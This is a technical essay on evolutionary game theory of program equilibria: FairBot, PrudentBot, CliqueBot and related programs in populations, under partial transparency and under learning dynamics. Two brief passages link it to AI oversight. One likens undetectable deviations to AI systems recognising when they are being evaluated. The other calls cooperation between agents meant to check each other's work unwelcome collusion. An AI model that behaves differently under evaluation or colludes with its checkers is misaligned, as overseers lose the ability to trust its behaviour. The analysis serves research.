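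Subtracting the same k from FairBot's payoff in every match is a simplification. FairBot can stop searching as soon as it finds a proof, but against DefectBot there is no proof to find, so it uses up its whole search budget. Let a be the payoff FairBot loses to a successful search and b the payoff it loses to a failed one. The share of the population that FairBot needs in order to spread among defectors is then b/(2 − a + b), which is close to zero whenever b is small, even if a isn't. If a is close to 0 and b is 1, FairBot needs a third of the population. If b is above 1, FairBot loses more against DefectBot by searching than CooperateBot loses by being exploited (own calculations). A FairBot that could quickly detect when there is no proof to find would avoid most of this problem.

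### Comparison with tit-for-tat in finite populations

The results for tit-for-tat in finite populations are a good check on the objection because its cycle differs greatly from FairBot's only in the return from defection to cooperation. At that step, tit-for-tat always has to pass a threshold, whereas FairBot has to only if finding proofs lowers its fitness.

The next table shows the share of time a population spends defecting, alongside the earlier results for tit-for-tat. Our calculations use the same imitation rule and very rare mutations of all types, and again count one match between programs as ten rounds. A cost of 0.01 is 0.5% of the payoff from mutual cooperation, and a cost of 0.1 is 5%.

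| Population size | Tit-for-tat, no cost | FairBot, no cost | FairBot, cost 0.01 | FairBot, cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| 100 | 17% | 9% | 14% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 1% | 63% | about 100% |

When FairBots bear no cost, defection becomes rarer as the population grows, the reverse of what happens to tit-for-tat in large populations. A cost of 0.01 is enough to restore the earlier pattern, in which cooperation does best in populations of intermediate size. In a population of 1,000, a cost of 0.1 reduces a single FairBot's chance of displacing defectors from 3.4% to 0.14% and raises a single CooperateBot's chance of displacing FairBots from 0.1% to 9.5% (own calculations).

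FairBot still has one advantage over tit-for-tat when the payoff deducted for its proof search is small. In a mixed population, tit-for-tat scores 9 more than an unconditional cooperator in each ten-round match with a defector, while FairBot scores 10 more, minus that deduction.

The table probably overstates the danger of drift where mutations are common, because it assumes mutations so rare that no defectors are present to give FairBot an advantage while CooperateBot spreads. The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues include neither mutation nor a penalty for proof search, so they don't test the versions of the objection that work. The objection is strongest when defectors are too rare to select against CooperateBot and when each proof search noticeably reduces the payoff from cooperation.

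## Whether stricter programs stop the drift

A FairBot population drifts because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so a program that cooperates with fewer opponents might prevent the drift. CliqueBot is the strictest, since it cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. PrudentBot cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it and defect against DefectBot.

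### What a clique pays for its stability

CliqueBot is a strict equilibrium, and so an ESS, because it defects against every mutant. This includes mutants whose code differs only in harmless ways. In a podcast interview, AXRP episode 49 (2026), Caspar Oesterheld compares a program that cooperates if the two codes are equal and otherwise defects with one that defects if they differ and otherwise cooperates. Both programs follow CliqueBot's rule, but they defect against each other because their code differs. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on one text, but he thinks matching code is very difficult for people who write complicated programs independently.

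In a population, the damage depends on how often the code changes. Suppose CliqueBots pick up harmless edits at a rate m per unit of time and no two edits produce the same text. An edited program earns nothing from anyone, and the original clique's share x settles where 2x(1 − x) = m. With m = 0.1, the clique keeps 95% of the population and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.8. If m is above 0.5, the equation has no solution and the clique disappears, because edits appear faster than selection can remove them (own calculations). The same edits don't lower payoffs in a FairBot population if the proof budgets are large enough.

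Rival cliques do more damage. If two equally large populations with different CliqueBots merge, everyone's average payoff per match drops from 2 to 1. If one clique is larger, it can drive out the other, even if the smaller one has the better program. At shares of 60% and 40%, the smaller clique would need an advantage of more than 0.4 per match to win (own calculation). Barasz and colleagues consider giving CliqueBot a list of codes to accept, but object that this fixes in advance which programs it cooperates with instead of letting it work that out.

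No cooperative program can avoid this drawback and still be an ESS. Let s be a deterministic program that cooperates with its copies, and let m be a different program that cooperates with s and with its own copies. If s also cooperates with m, both programs earn 2 in every match, so s fails the ESS test. A copy of s with an extra comment is such an m unless the comment makes one of the two programs defect, so a cooperative ESS must be a program for which adding a comment leads to defection (own derivation).

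This makes the ESS test too demanding for programs that read code, since the test doesn't distinguish an edited FairBot from a CooperateBot. Researchers on program equilibrium usually want robustness to harmless edits, but they haven't defined a formal test for it. Oesterheld recalls in the interview that a game theorist who visited his conference poster found this strange.

### The secret handshake

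Like FairBot, CliqueBot can enter a population of DefectBots because it loses nothing to them and earns 2 from its copies. The economist Arthur Robson described this route in 1990 and called it the secret handshake. A mutant gives a signal that the residents ignore, cooperates with anyone who gives the same signal, and treats everyone else as the residents do.

A mutant can copy a signal without copying the behaviour that goes with it. Suppose a program cooperates with any code that contains a certain word. A cheat that contains the word and always defects earns 3 against this program, which loses 1. The two get the same payoffs against each other as DefectBot and CooperateBot, so the cheats take over and the population defects again until mutants start using a new word (own derivation). Something like this may have happened in an early tournament of code-reading programs. Oesterheld recalls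 on AXRP that many entries checked for simple features of the text, such as a particular word, and he thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

A program can't copy CliqueBot's signal and then defect, because the signal is CliqueBot's entire code, and any program with that code behaves like CliqueBot. FairBot doesn't need a signal, since it looks for a proof about the opponent's move.

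### PrudentBot among FairBots and CooperateBots

Let c, f and p be the shares of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, and suppose first that searching for proofs does not reduce an agent's payoff. When PrudentBot is rare, it earns 2 from each FairBot and 3 from each CooperateBot, which averages 2 + c. The residents earn 2, so PrudentBot can invade whenever there are any CooperateBots. DefectBot can invade only when CooperateBots exceed two thirds of the population.

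When PrudentBot makes up a share p of the population, CooperateBot earns 2 − 3p while FairBot still earns 2, so CooperateBot declines until it disappears. Under the replicator equation, f/(1 + 2p), where f is FairBot's share, stays constant during this decline, which determines the final mixture of FairBot and PrudentBot. The next table shows that mixture for populations that begin with a negligible number of PrudentBots (own calculations).

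| CooperateBot before | FairBot before | PrudentBot after | FairBot after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 4% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 67% | 33% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 75% | 25% |

Some CooperateBots can survive a DefectBot outbreak, but PrudentBot eliminates them all. PrudentBot then has no advantage over FairBot, because both earn 2 from each other and from their own kind. Its share of the population drifts, and if PrudentBot dies out by chance, CooperateBot can drift in again.

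In a very large population, mutation helps keep PrudentBot common. Suppose FairBots and PrudentBots each turn into CooperateBots at a small rate m, PrudentBots turn into FairBots at a small rate n, and nothing turns into a PrudentBot. PrudentBot's share settles at m/(m + 3n) and CooperateBot's at m/3 + n. If both rates are 0.1%, PrudentBot makes up 25% of the population and CooperateBot only 0.13% (own derivation). The steady supply of CooperateBots gives PrudentBot enough extra payoff to offset its losses to mutation. Without PrudentBot, a similar balance of mutation and selection left CooperateBot with as much as half the population.

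Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and make the person it infects much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so it acts like a CooperateBot. Nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Barasz and colleagues think many things in the world are CooperateBots in this sense, and that people are right to "defect" against them without hesitation.

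Oesterheld is less sure, because a strategic player might have submitted the CooperateBot. On AXRP he describes a player who chooses at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. An opponent that defects against CooperateBot therefore loses the second program's cooperation.

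That next program follows the same rule as TitForTatBot in the library that Duclaux and colleagues studied. Most runs with that library ended with a mixture of FairBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. PrudentBot earns 1 more than FairBot from each CooperateBot but 2 less from each TitForTatBot, so it can invade such a mixture only if there are more than twice as many CooperateBots as TitForTatBots (own calculation).

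### What gets past PrudentBot

A program that defects against DefectBot's exact code and cooperates with every other program passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so it earns 2 among PrudentBots and can spread by drift. But a DefectBot with one extra space in its code can exploit it. Once the program exceeds two thirds of the population, this altered DefectBot can invade, just as the original can invade a mixture of FairBot and CooperateBot (own derivation).

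PrudentBot could test its opponents against more defectors, but a mutant could make exceptions for those too. Such mutants may be rarer than CooperateBot, because they must contain the code of each defector in the test. PrudentBot also cooperates with JustBot, and programs that compare code can exploit JustBot.

Barasz and colleagues found a more general obstacle to designing the best possible program. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot scores 2, while FairBot and PrudentBot score 0.

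In a population, though, TrollBot gets a payoff of 0 against FairBot, PrudentBot and its own copies, so selection removes it where these are common (own calculations). Failing to be optimal against every possible opponent is therefore less serious for evolutionary stability than it may seem. PrudentBot's more serious problem is the gullible program, which spreads without lowering the residents' payoffs.

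All of this assumes that PrudentBot can search proofs of any length. Critch and colleagues considered it unclear in 2022 whether existing results in logic were adequate for bounded versions of all modal agents. If no proof within the length limit can show that a search has failed, the bounded PrudentBot acts exactly like DefectBot here, so it can enter only when c exceeds two thirds (own calculation).

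### When stricter checks cost more

PrudentBot does more checking than FairBot, so it should face a larger penalty. In *Prisoners' Dilemma with Costs to Modeling*, Garrabrant reduces each program's payoff in proportion to the depth of its reasoning about proofs. CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0 and lose nothing, FairBot has depth 1 and loses e, and PrudentBot has depth 2 and loses 2e.

As with the flat cost considered earlier, mutual FairBot is then no longer an equilibrium, while mutual DefectBot is a stable one. The forum post nevertheless finds a cooperative equilibrium that mixes CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. It uses P = 1 and S = 0, but the same three programs can coexist with the payoffs used here. When there are no DefectBots, they earn:

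- CooperateBot: 2 − 3p
- FairBot: 2 − e
- PrudentBot: 2 + c − 2e

The three programs' payoffs are equal when p = e/3 and c = e, which leaves a share of 1 − 4e/3 for FairBot. With e = 0.1, the mixture is 10% CooperateBot, 87% FairBot and 3% PrudentBot, and each program earns 1.9. DefectBot would earn 3e, so it can't invade while e is below 1/2 (own calculations).

CooperateBot skips the work of checking for defectors, and FairBot skips the work of checking for CooperateBots. The post shows why these two checks are enough, without a third against programs that skip the second, and so on without end. PrudentBot makes up for its extra computation by exploiting CooperateBots, and CooperateBot loses to PrudentBot exactly what it gains by not searching. The post also argues that no other modal agent could do better against this mixture. To do so, a program would have to cooperate with FairBot and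 defect against CooperateBot at a depth of only 1, but a program of that depth can't tell the two apart.

An equilibrium can still be unstable. In the post's simulations, a small disturbance led to a very slow outward spiral, though the post gives no proof. The Jacobian of the replicator equation, restricted to these three programs, confirms the result. At the rest point, its trace is 2e²/3 and its determinant is e²(1 − 4e/3). The determinant is positive for e below 3/4, so the positive trace makes the rest point unstable. For general payoffs, the trace is

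e²(2R − T − S) / ((R − S)(T − R)),

so the population spirals outward whenever 2R is greater than T + S (own derivation). This is the usual case, in which two players earn more by both cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other.

With e = 0.1, each turn takes about 68 units of time and increases the distance from the rest point by 25%. With e = 0.01, a turn takes about 630 units and increases the distance by only 2% (own calculations). By contrast, the mixture of CooperateBot, FairBot and DefectBot more than doubled its distance from the rest point with every turn at a cost of 0.1.

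Far from the rest point, the population cycles as CooperateBot replaces FairBot, PrudentBot replaces CooperateBot, and FairBot replaces PrudentBot. At e = 0.1, each round eventually takes 3.5 times as long as the one before, and the population is nearly all FairBot for about 80% of the time. DefectBot gains only while CooperateBot is common, which is about 10% of the time, and loses much more during the rest of the cycle (own derivation). In the post's simulations of all four programs, the population also cycled this way for small costs and almost all starting mixtures, and DefectBot fell to a very small share.

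The post also describes a model in which programs enter one at a time, and each permanently takes whichever form does best against the existing population. No entrant became a DefectBot unless the population started with very few FairBots and PrudentBots.

Real populations can't go through ever larger cycles, because a program that becomes too rare dies out. If mutation keeps supplying the rare programs, the population can settle near the mixture. Suppose programs mutate into CooperateBots and PrudentBots, each at rate n. For small e, the mixture becomes stable when n is above roughly e³/6, which is about 0.02% per unit of time for e = 0.1 (own derivation). The earlier mixture with DefectBot needed a mutation rate of 0.8% at the same e.

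If mutations are very rare, the programs hardly ever coexist, and PrudentBot helps only if running it reduces its payoff very little. The next table adds PrudentBot to the earlier calculations for a population of 1,000, with the same imitation rule and all mutant types equally likely (own calculations).

| Cost of FairBot | Cost of PrudentBot | Time spent defecting without PrudentBot | Time spent defecting with PrudentBot |
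|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 26% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 98% | 96% |

When CooperateBot has taken over, PrudentBot is about as likely as DefectBot to replace it, so many cycles no longer pass through defection. If its cost is low, PrudentBot can also displace defectors, as FairBot can. At the highest cost in the table, only FairBot has a realistic chance of displacing them, and that chance is so small that a population that starts to defect keeps defecting for a very long time.

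### Whether different designs cooperate when they meet

A strict program that shuts out other cooperators protects a population at their expense. CliqueBot shuts out all of them. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) checks four designs that are more tolerant: FairBot, CIMCIC (a similar proof-based program), PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot. The last, his one-shot counterpart of tit-for-tat, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent.

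All four cooperate with each other if PrudentBot relaxes its second test. The proof for FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot resembles the one for two FairBots. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates, either outright or by copying FairBot. A proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would therefore make FairBot cooperate, and so make the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

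To cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, PrudentBot has to relax its test, because that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The note gives PrudentBot a threshold θ, the minimum probability with which an opponent must provably defect against DefectBot. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is 1, PrudentBot defects. With the payoffs used here, it then earns 3ε on average and the ε-grounded FairBot loses ε (own calculation).

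The ε-grounded FairBot also loses ε to each DefectBot, so unlike FairBot, it can't invade defectors from an arbitrarily small share. It must exceed a threshold of ε/(2(1 − ε)) of the population, or 2.6% for ε = 0.05. Tit-for-tat has the same threshold in a repeated game with continuation probability 1 − ε, which fits the close analogy Oesterheld drew between it and the ε-grounded FairBot. Compatibility with FairBot helps, because at the same ε, even a single ε-grounded FairBot earns more than the defectors once FairBots make up about 2.4% of the population (own calculations).

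A smaller ε lowers the threshold but makes the program slower. Two ε-grounded FairBots call each other about 1/ε times before one of them cooperates outright. Daniel Filan, interviewing Oesterheld on AXRP, finds this wasteful compared with a proof by Löb's theorem, whose length doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld largely agrees, but suggests a clever compiler could detect the pattern and skip most of the calls.

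Simulation is more practical than proof when the opponent is hard to interpret. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but a program can still run the network. Their programs extend the ε-grounded FairBot to more players and longer memories. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both opponents can start a chain of simulations that never all finish. To prevent this, the programs use shared random numbers to set the number of earlier rounds. Each program then simulates those rounds in order and chooses its move based on the whole history.

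With shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold them to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, these programs can't support all the equilibria that programs comparing code can.

The longer memory also lets a simulating program keep CooperateBot out. One such program plays win-stay, lose-shift with a defection in the first round, where ε = 0.05 is the chance that there are no earlier rounds to simulate. Two copies defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, so they earn 1.9 on average. CooperateBot earns −1 against this program in every match. DefectBot earns about 1.46, because the program cooperates with it in every second round, but this is still less than the residents earn.

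FairBot can't prove that this program is certain to cooperate, so it defects and also earns 1.46, while the program loses about 0.49 (own calculations).

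## How much the programs must know about each other

Every result so far assumes that each program reads its opponent's exact code. A real program may know only how its opponent has behaved in tests or which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues extend the program game to such cases by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the code.

### Acting on a belief

A belief assigns each program in the library a probability of being the opponent. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines which belief a program receives for each actual opponent. FairBot works out which programs it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, then adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches the caution threshold, a fixed number between 0 and 1. The same procedure turns any other program into one that acts on beliefs.

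Suppose the library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, and each FairBot assigns a probability of 60% to its true opponent and 20% to each of the other two programs. When two FairBots meet, each assigns 60% to FairBot and 20% to CooperateBot, a total of 80%, so they cooperate at a caution of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Against DefectBot the total is only 40%, so FairBot defects at a caution of 0.8, but at 0.4 it would cooperate and lose 1. A FairBot that acts on beliefs can therefore be exploitable even if its proof system is sound.

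The transparency level t measures how informative the beliefs are. Let B be an opponent drawn at random from N equally likely programs, and let S be one program drawn at random from the resulting belief. Then

t = 1 − H(B | S) / log₂ N,

where log₂ N is the initial uncertainty about the opponent in bits and H(B | S) is the average uncertainty left after seeing S. At t = 0 the belief reveals nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary game. At t = 1 it identifies the opponent. In the example, 1.37 of the initial 1.58 bits remain, so t is about 0.14.

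Suppose the belief gives each wrong program a probability e. FairBot recognises its copies only if 1 − e is at least the caution threshold, and it rejects DefectBot only if 2e is below it. The next table shows how large e can be with both conditions met (own calculations).

| Caution | Limit on e | What goes wrong beyond the limit | Transparency at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | 0.05 |
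| 0.8 | 0.20 | FairBots defect against each other | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | FairBots defect against each other | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | FairBots defect against each other | 1 |

### Deviations that the opponent can't see

FairBot keeps defectors out because a player who switches to a defecting program also changes the information FairBot receives. Duclaux and colleagues study games without this link. In their definition, a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive and every move, another program looks the same to the opponent and makes that move on that belief. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as equilibria of the ordinary game, so the only such outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

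To see why, suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium, and one player replaces their program with a lookalike that defects. The opponent receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and the player who switched earns 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. Mutual defection, however, is an equilibrium at every transparency level, because DefectBot defects whatever belief it receives.

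The condition requires every group of indistinguishable programs to contain at least one program for each move, so with two moves there can be at most half as many different beliefs as programs. Full transparency violates this because each program produces a different belief.

If a program can test its opponent but not see its code, the opponent may be able to deviate undetected. The opponent can pass every test and behave differently on all other inputs, so tests deter defection only if it can't tell them apart from a real match. Duclaux and colleagues compare this problem to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

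Defectors that look like cooperators spread among them, as the cheats did among users of a secret handshake. If at least two different beliefs are possible, mutants that look different from DefectBot can still enter a population of defectors, so undetectable deviations prevent lasting cooperation but allow brief episodes of it (own derivation).

### Where cooperation begins

To study the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues used two kinds of imprecise signal to identify the eight programs in their main library. Behavioural signals are based on the number of opponents, out of eight, against which two programs make different moves under full transparency. FairBot differs from TitForTatBot against two of them and from DefectBot against three. Code signals are based on the number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's, divided by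 the size of the larger tree.

The probability that the belief assigns to each program is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the program's distance from the true opponent. A small τ concentrates the belief on the true opponent, and a large τ spreads it evenly. Duclaux and colleagues chose values of τ that produce 101 transparency levels from 0 to 1 and combined each level with nine caution thresholds. For each combination, they computed all equilibria and followed randomly drawn populations under the replicator equation.

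The table gives the lowest transparency level on this grid at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more information to cooperate, and at a caution of 1 they need certainty. Code signals support cooperation at lower levels of information than behavioural signals when caution is 0.7 or less, but the reverse is true at 0.8 and 0.9.

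Cooperation appears abruptly as t increases. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is full defection. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it even though full defection is still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues point out that such cooperation is unwelcome collusion if the agents are supposed to check each other's work.

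Below the critical level, nearly all populations end in defection. The exceptions occur with behavioural signals, in three narrow ranges of t: 0.03 at caution 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 at caution 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 at caution 0.9. In these ranges, populations keep cycling among CupodBot, FairBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperate in about 20% of matches.

The jumps occur because each program's move against another changes at a particular transparency level. At caution 0.7 with behavioural signals, two FairBots begin to cooperate at t = 0.437, so the reported value is 0.44, the next point on the grid. At caution 0.8, full cooperation starts at t = 0.48, although two FairBots defect against each other until t is about 0.58. Between those levels, TitForTatBot sustains cooperation. Two TitForTatBots already cooperate at lower levels, but FairBot exploits them until t reaches 0.472,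 when it identifies them with enough confidence to cooperate.

OBot exploits TitForTatBot under full transparency but can't do so here, because it behaves so much like DefectBot that TitForTatBot defects against both. A fully cooperative population therefore contains no FairBots at transparency levels between 0.48 and about 0.58. At caution 0.9, the same is true at transparency levels between 0.66 and about 0.74 (own calculations). Partial transparency can therefore favour cooperation while eliminating the programs that search for proofs.

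These thresholds depend on the default assumption that no short enough proof can show that a search has failed. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still wins at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency, so Duclaux and colleagues don't claim a single threshold there.

With behavioural signals, the eight programs produce eight different beliefs whenever t is above 0, so a program that knew the transparency map could identify its opponent from the belief, however blurred. The theorem on undetectable deviations therefore doesn't explain the defection below the critical levels. The eight programs only add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution threshold, so the critical levels depend on that rule as well as on the information (own observation).

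### More cautious mutants

All eight programs in a simulation have the same caution threshold. This matters because a mutant with a higher threshold can undermine cooperation.

Suppose a population of FairBots with caution 0.8 cooperates at some transparency level below 1. A mutant FairBot with caution 1 makes the same moves as the residents whenever it knows its opponent for certain, so behavioural signals can't distinguish the two, and the residents cooperate with it. But the mutant is never certain, so it always defects. When it meets a resident, the mutant earns 3 and the resident loses 1. Two mutants earn 0 from each other. The mutants therefore act as DefectBots and the residents as CooperateBots, and selection drives the population to full defection (own derivation).

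Cooperation can survive such mutants only if the signal also reveals how cautious a program is, or how it behaves when uncertain. The experiment measures how much programs must know to cooperate at a given level of caution, but it doesn't test whether that level is evolutionarily stable.

### Judging partners by their past conduct

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models how people decide whether to trust a stranger based on a few reports of past dealings. Members of a very large population meet at random, and before each match, a player sees a few randomly chosen moves that the partner made against others. A small share of the population follows fixed strategies regardless of how well those strategies do, so a partner's record helps predict what the partner will do next.

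Always defecting is stable in this model however many past moves players see. Whether cooperation can also be stable depends on whether a player gains more by defecting against a defector or against a cooperator. If the gain is larger against a defector, seeing two of a partner's past moves is enough for cooperation to be stable. Everyone then cooperates if they see no defections and defects if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some players defect and others cooperate.

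If the gain from defecting is larger against a cooperator than against a defector, only defection is stable, at least when strategies depend solely on the partner's record. In that case, players who sometimes defect do best to defect against partners with good records, so players who always defect receive at least as much cooperation as anyone else.

In the game used here, defecting gains exactly 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects. A recorded defection also hurts a player's reputation equally whoever the partner was, so players have no strict reason to treat partners with bad records differently. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation can still be an equilibrium in this borderline case, but only defection is evolutionarily stable.

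Cooperation returns with a different kind of record, which shows whether a past match had a conflict, meaning that at least one player defected, but not who defected. Defecting against a likely defector then does little extra damage to a player's own record, since the match will probably count as a conflict anyway. Players therefore have a reason to defect against opponents with bad records and cooperate with those who have good ones.

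The punishment must be strong enough to deter defection without spreading it. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1, and a cooperator loses 3 when a partner defects. A conflict on a player's record must therefore cause at least 1/3 of a defection against that player on average. But each conflict goes on both players' records. If it caused at least 1/2 of a defection through each record, every conflict would lead to at least one new conflict on average, and defection would spread through the population. With the payoffs used here, values between 1/3 and 1/2 meet both conditions (own calculation), and Heller and Mohlin prove that cooperation is stable in such games if players see at least two past matches. In games where the temptation to defect is too strong, no value meets both conditions.

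### Why a record is weaker than a proof

FairBot can invade a population of DefectBots from any positive share, but defectors are stable when players see only past conduct. *Stable Observable Behavior* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) explains why the secret handshake fails in that case. To avoid losing to the residents, a mutant must defect against them. It then has the same record as a resident, so mutants can't recognise each other and must defect among themselves too.

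If FairBots made up 1% of a population of DefectBots and already cooperated with each other, 99% of their recorded moves would still be defections. A player who saw two of those moves would see only defections about 98% of the time (own calculation). A player who read FairBot's code instead could work out that it would cooperate with a copy, even if the two had never met.

The behavioural signals used by Duclaux and colleagues fall between a record and a proof. Each signal describes how a program acts against a fixed set of eight opponents, so the signals of FairBot and DefectBot differ in three moves even if every program in the population is a DefectBot.

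Heller and Mohlin also let players exchange messages before the match that slightly reduce the sender's payoff, which makes the handshake possible again. If defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, cooperation becomes the only stable outcome. If it gains more against a cooperator, no state is stable, and the population occasionally moves between cooperation and defection.

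Records can also penalise players for defending themselves. A FairBot that has met many DefectBots has a long record of defections, so it looks like a defector to anyone who sees only its moves. Heller and Mohlin show that hiding what a player did against defectors solves this problem and makes cooperation possible in every Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest joint payoff. A FairBot that reads another FairBot's code doesn't need this information hidden, because it looks only for a proof about the present match.

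## What changes when agents learn instead of reproducing

A learning agent can drop a program without dying and adopt one that nobody around it uses. Whether the results for populations also hold for learners depends on how agents change their choices. Under one of the simplest rules, the results hold unchanged.

### A learner that follows the replicator equation

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, compare a model of learning with a model of biological evolution. Under certain conditions, both models follow the replicator equation when the steps are very small. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, derive this result for a learning rule Cross published in 1973.

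A Cross learner holds a probability xᵢ for each program i. In each round it draws a program, submits it and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability of the program it used by r(1 − xᵢ) and multiplies every other probability by 1 − r. The probability of program i therefore rises when the learner uses i and falls by r·xᵢ when it uses anything else. If rᵢ is the average reward of program i and r̄ the learner's average reward, the expected change is

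xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)rᵢ − xᵢ(r̄ − xᵢrᵢ) = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of shares. If the learner multiplies every change by a small step size θ, many rounds pass before its probabilities change much, so good and bad luck average out.

Adding 2 to the payoffs used here and dividing by 6 puts them between 0 and 1. Suppose that two learners each submit FairBot with probability 20% and DefectBot with probability 80%. FairBot's average reward is then 0.4, DefectBot's is 0.333 and the overall average is 0.347. FairBot's probability rises by an expected 0.2 × 0.053 = 0.0107 times θ. The replicator equation with the original payoffs gives 0.064, six times as much, because the scaling divided the payoffs by 6 (own calculation). Learners also reinforce DefectBot whenever they submit it, but on average they reinforce FairBot more each time they submit that.

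The single equation describes a learner that plays against a copy of itself, or two learners that start with the same probabilities. Agents in a large population may hold different probabilities, so the population's state is a distribution over those probabilities. *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) describes how that distribution changes among Cross learners, with the replicator equation as a special case.

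### What the limit hides

Börgers and Sarin's limit holds over a finite time. Cabrales (2005), in *From Psychology to Game Theory*, describes their second result, that with any fixed step size a Cross learner eventually settles on a single program permanently. If it starts with some probability on every program, it could settle on any of them.

A learner can therefore settle on DefectBot even where the replicator equation leads to FairBot. The next table shows how likely a learner is to settle on FairBot when it chooses between these two programs, plays against a copy of itself and starts by choosing FairBot 1% of the time (own calculations, using a diffusion approximation).

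| Step size θ | Chance of settling on FairBot |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 18% |

Larger learning steps have much the same effect as a smaller population, because both give chance more influence. Neutral drift also returns. FairBot and CooperateBot earn the same, so the expected change in a learner's probability of choosing either one is zero. A learner that starts with a 30% probability of choosing CooperateBot therefore settles on it with probability 30% (own derivation).

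Cabrales also describes a rule by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev that avoids some of this noise. Their learner adds each payoff to a running total for the program it used and chooses programs in proportion to the totals. As the totals grow, each new payoff matters less, so the learner follows the replicator equation more and more closely.

Large steps can also change the average path. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three rules that all become the replicator equation as the step size shrinks to zero: reproduction in separate generations, imitation of players with higher payoffs, and exponential weights, a learning rule that multiplies each probability by an exponential function of the payoff. They use a game with two options, where each option's payoff falls as more players choose it. Reproduction converges to equilibrium at any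 step size. With large steps, imitation can become unstable or chaotic, and exponential weights almost always become chaotic.

During an outbreak of defection, FairBot's share never falls under the replicator equation, or under the first two rules at any workable step size, but it can fall under exponential weights. If half the population runs CooperateBot, nearly half runs DefectBot and very few run FairBot, then CooperateBot earns 0.5, DefectBot 1.5 and FairBot 1. With a step size of 1, FairBot loses 11% of its share in one step, although it earns about the average (own calculation). This happens because the exponential function raises DefectBot's weight for its high payoff by more than it lowers CooperateBot's for its low one.

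### Exploration as a kind of mutation

A Q-learner keeps a running estimate Qᵢ of what each program i earns. With softmax choice, also called Boltzmann exploration, it submits program i with probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ/τ), where τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.2, if one program's estimate is 0.2 higher than another's, the learner is about 2.7 times as likely to submit it, but can still submit the other.

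Bloembergen and colleagues report the equation that Tuyls and co-authors derived for this learner in 2003. With time rescaled so that the first part matches the replicator equation, it reads

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ) − τxᵢ(ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ).

The second part raises the probability of rare programs and lowers that of common ones. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) interprets this part as mutation at a level set by the temperature. Ordinary mutation adds copies of a program at a steady rate however rare it is, but here the inflow shrinks as xᵢ approaches zero. It shrinks more slowly than xᵢ does, so rare programs still recover quickly.

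In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) derive an equation of the same form from a model of agents that forget. The agents add up past rewards, but the totals decay at a rate α, and a parameter β sets how strongly the totals affect choice. The exploration strength is α/β. An agent with perfect memory (α = 0) therefore doesn't explore in this sense, and its equation reduces to the replicator equation.

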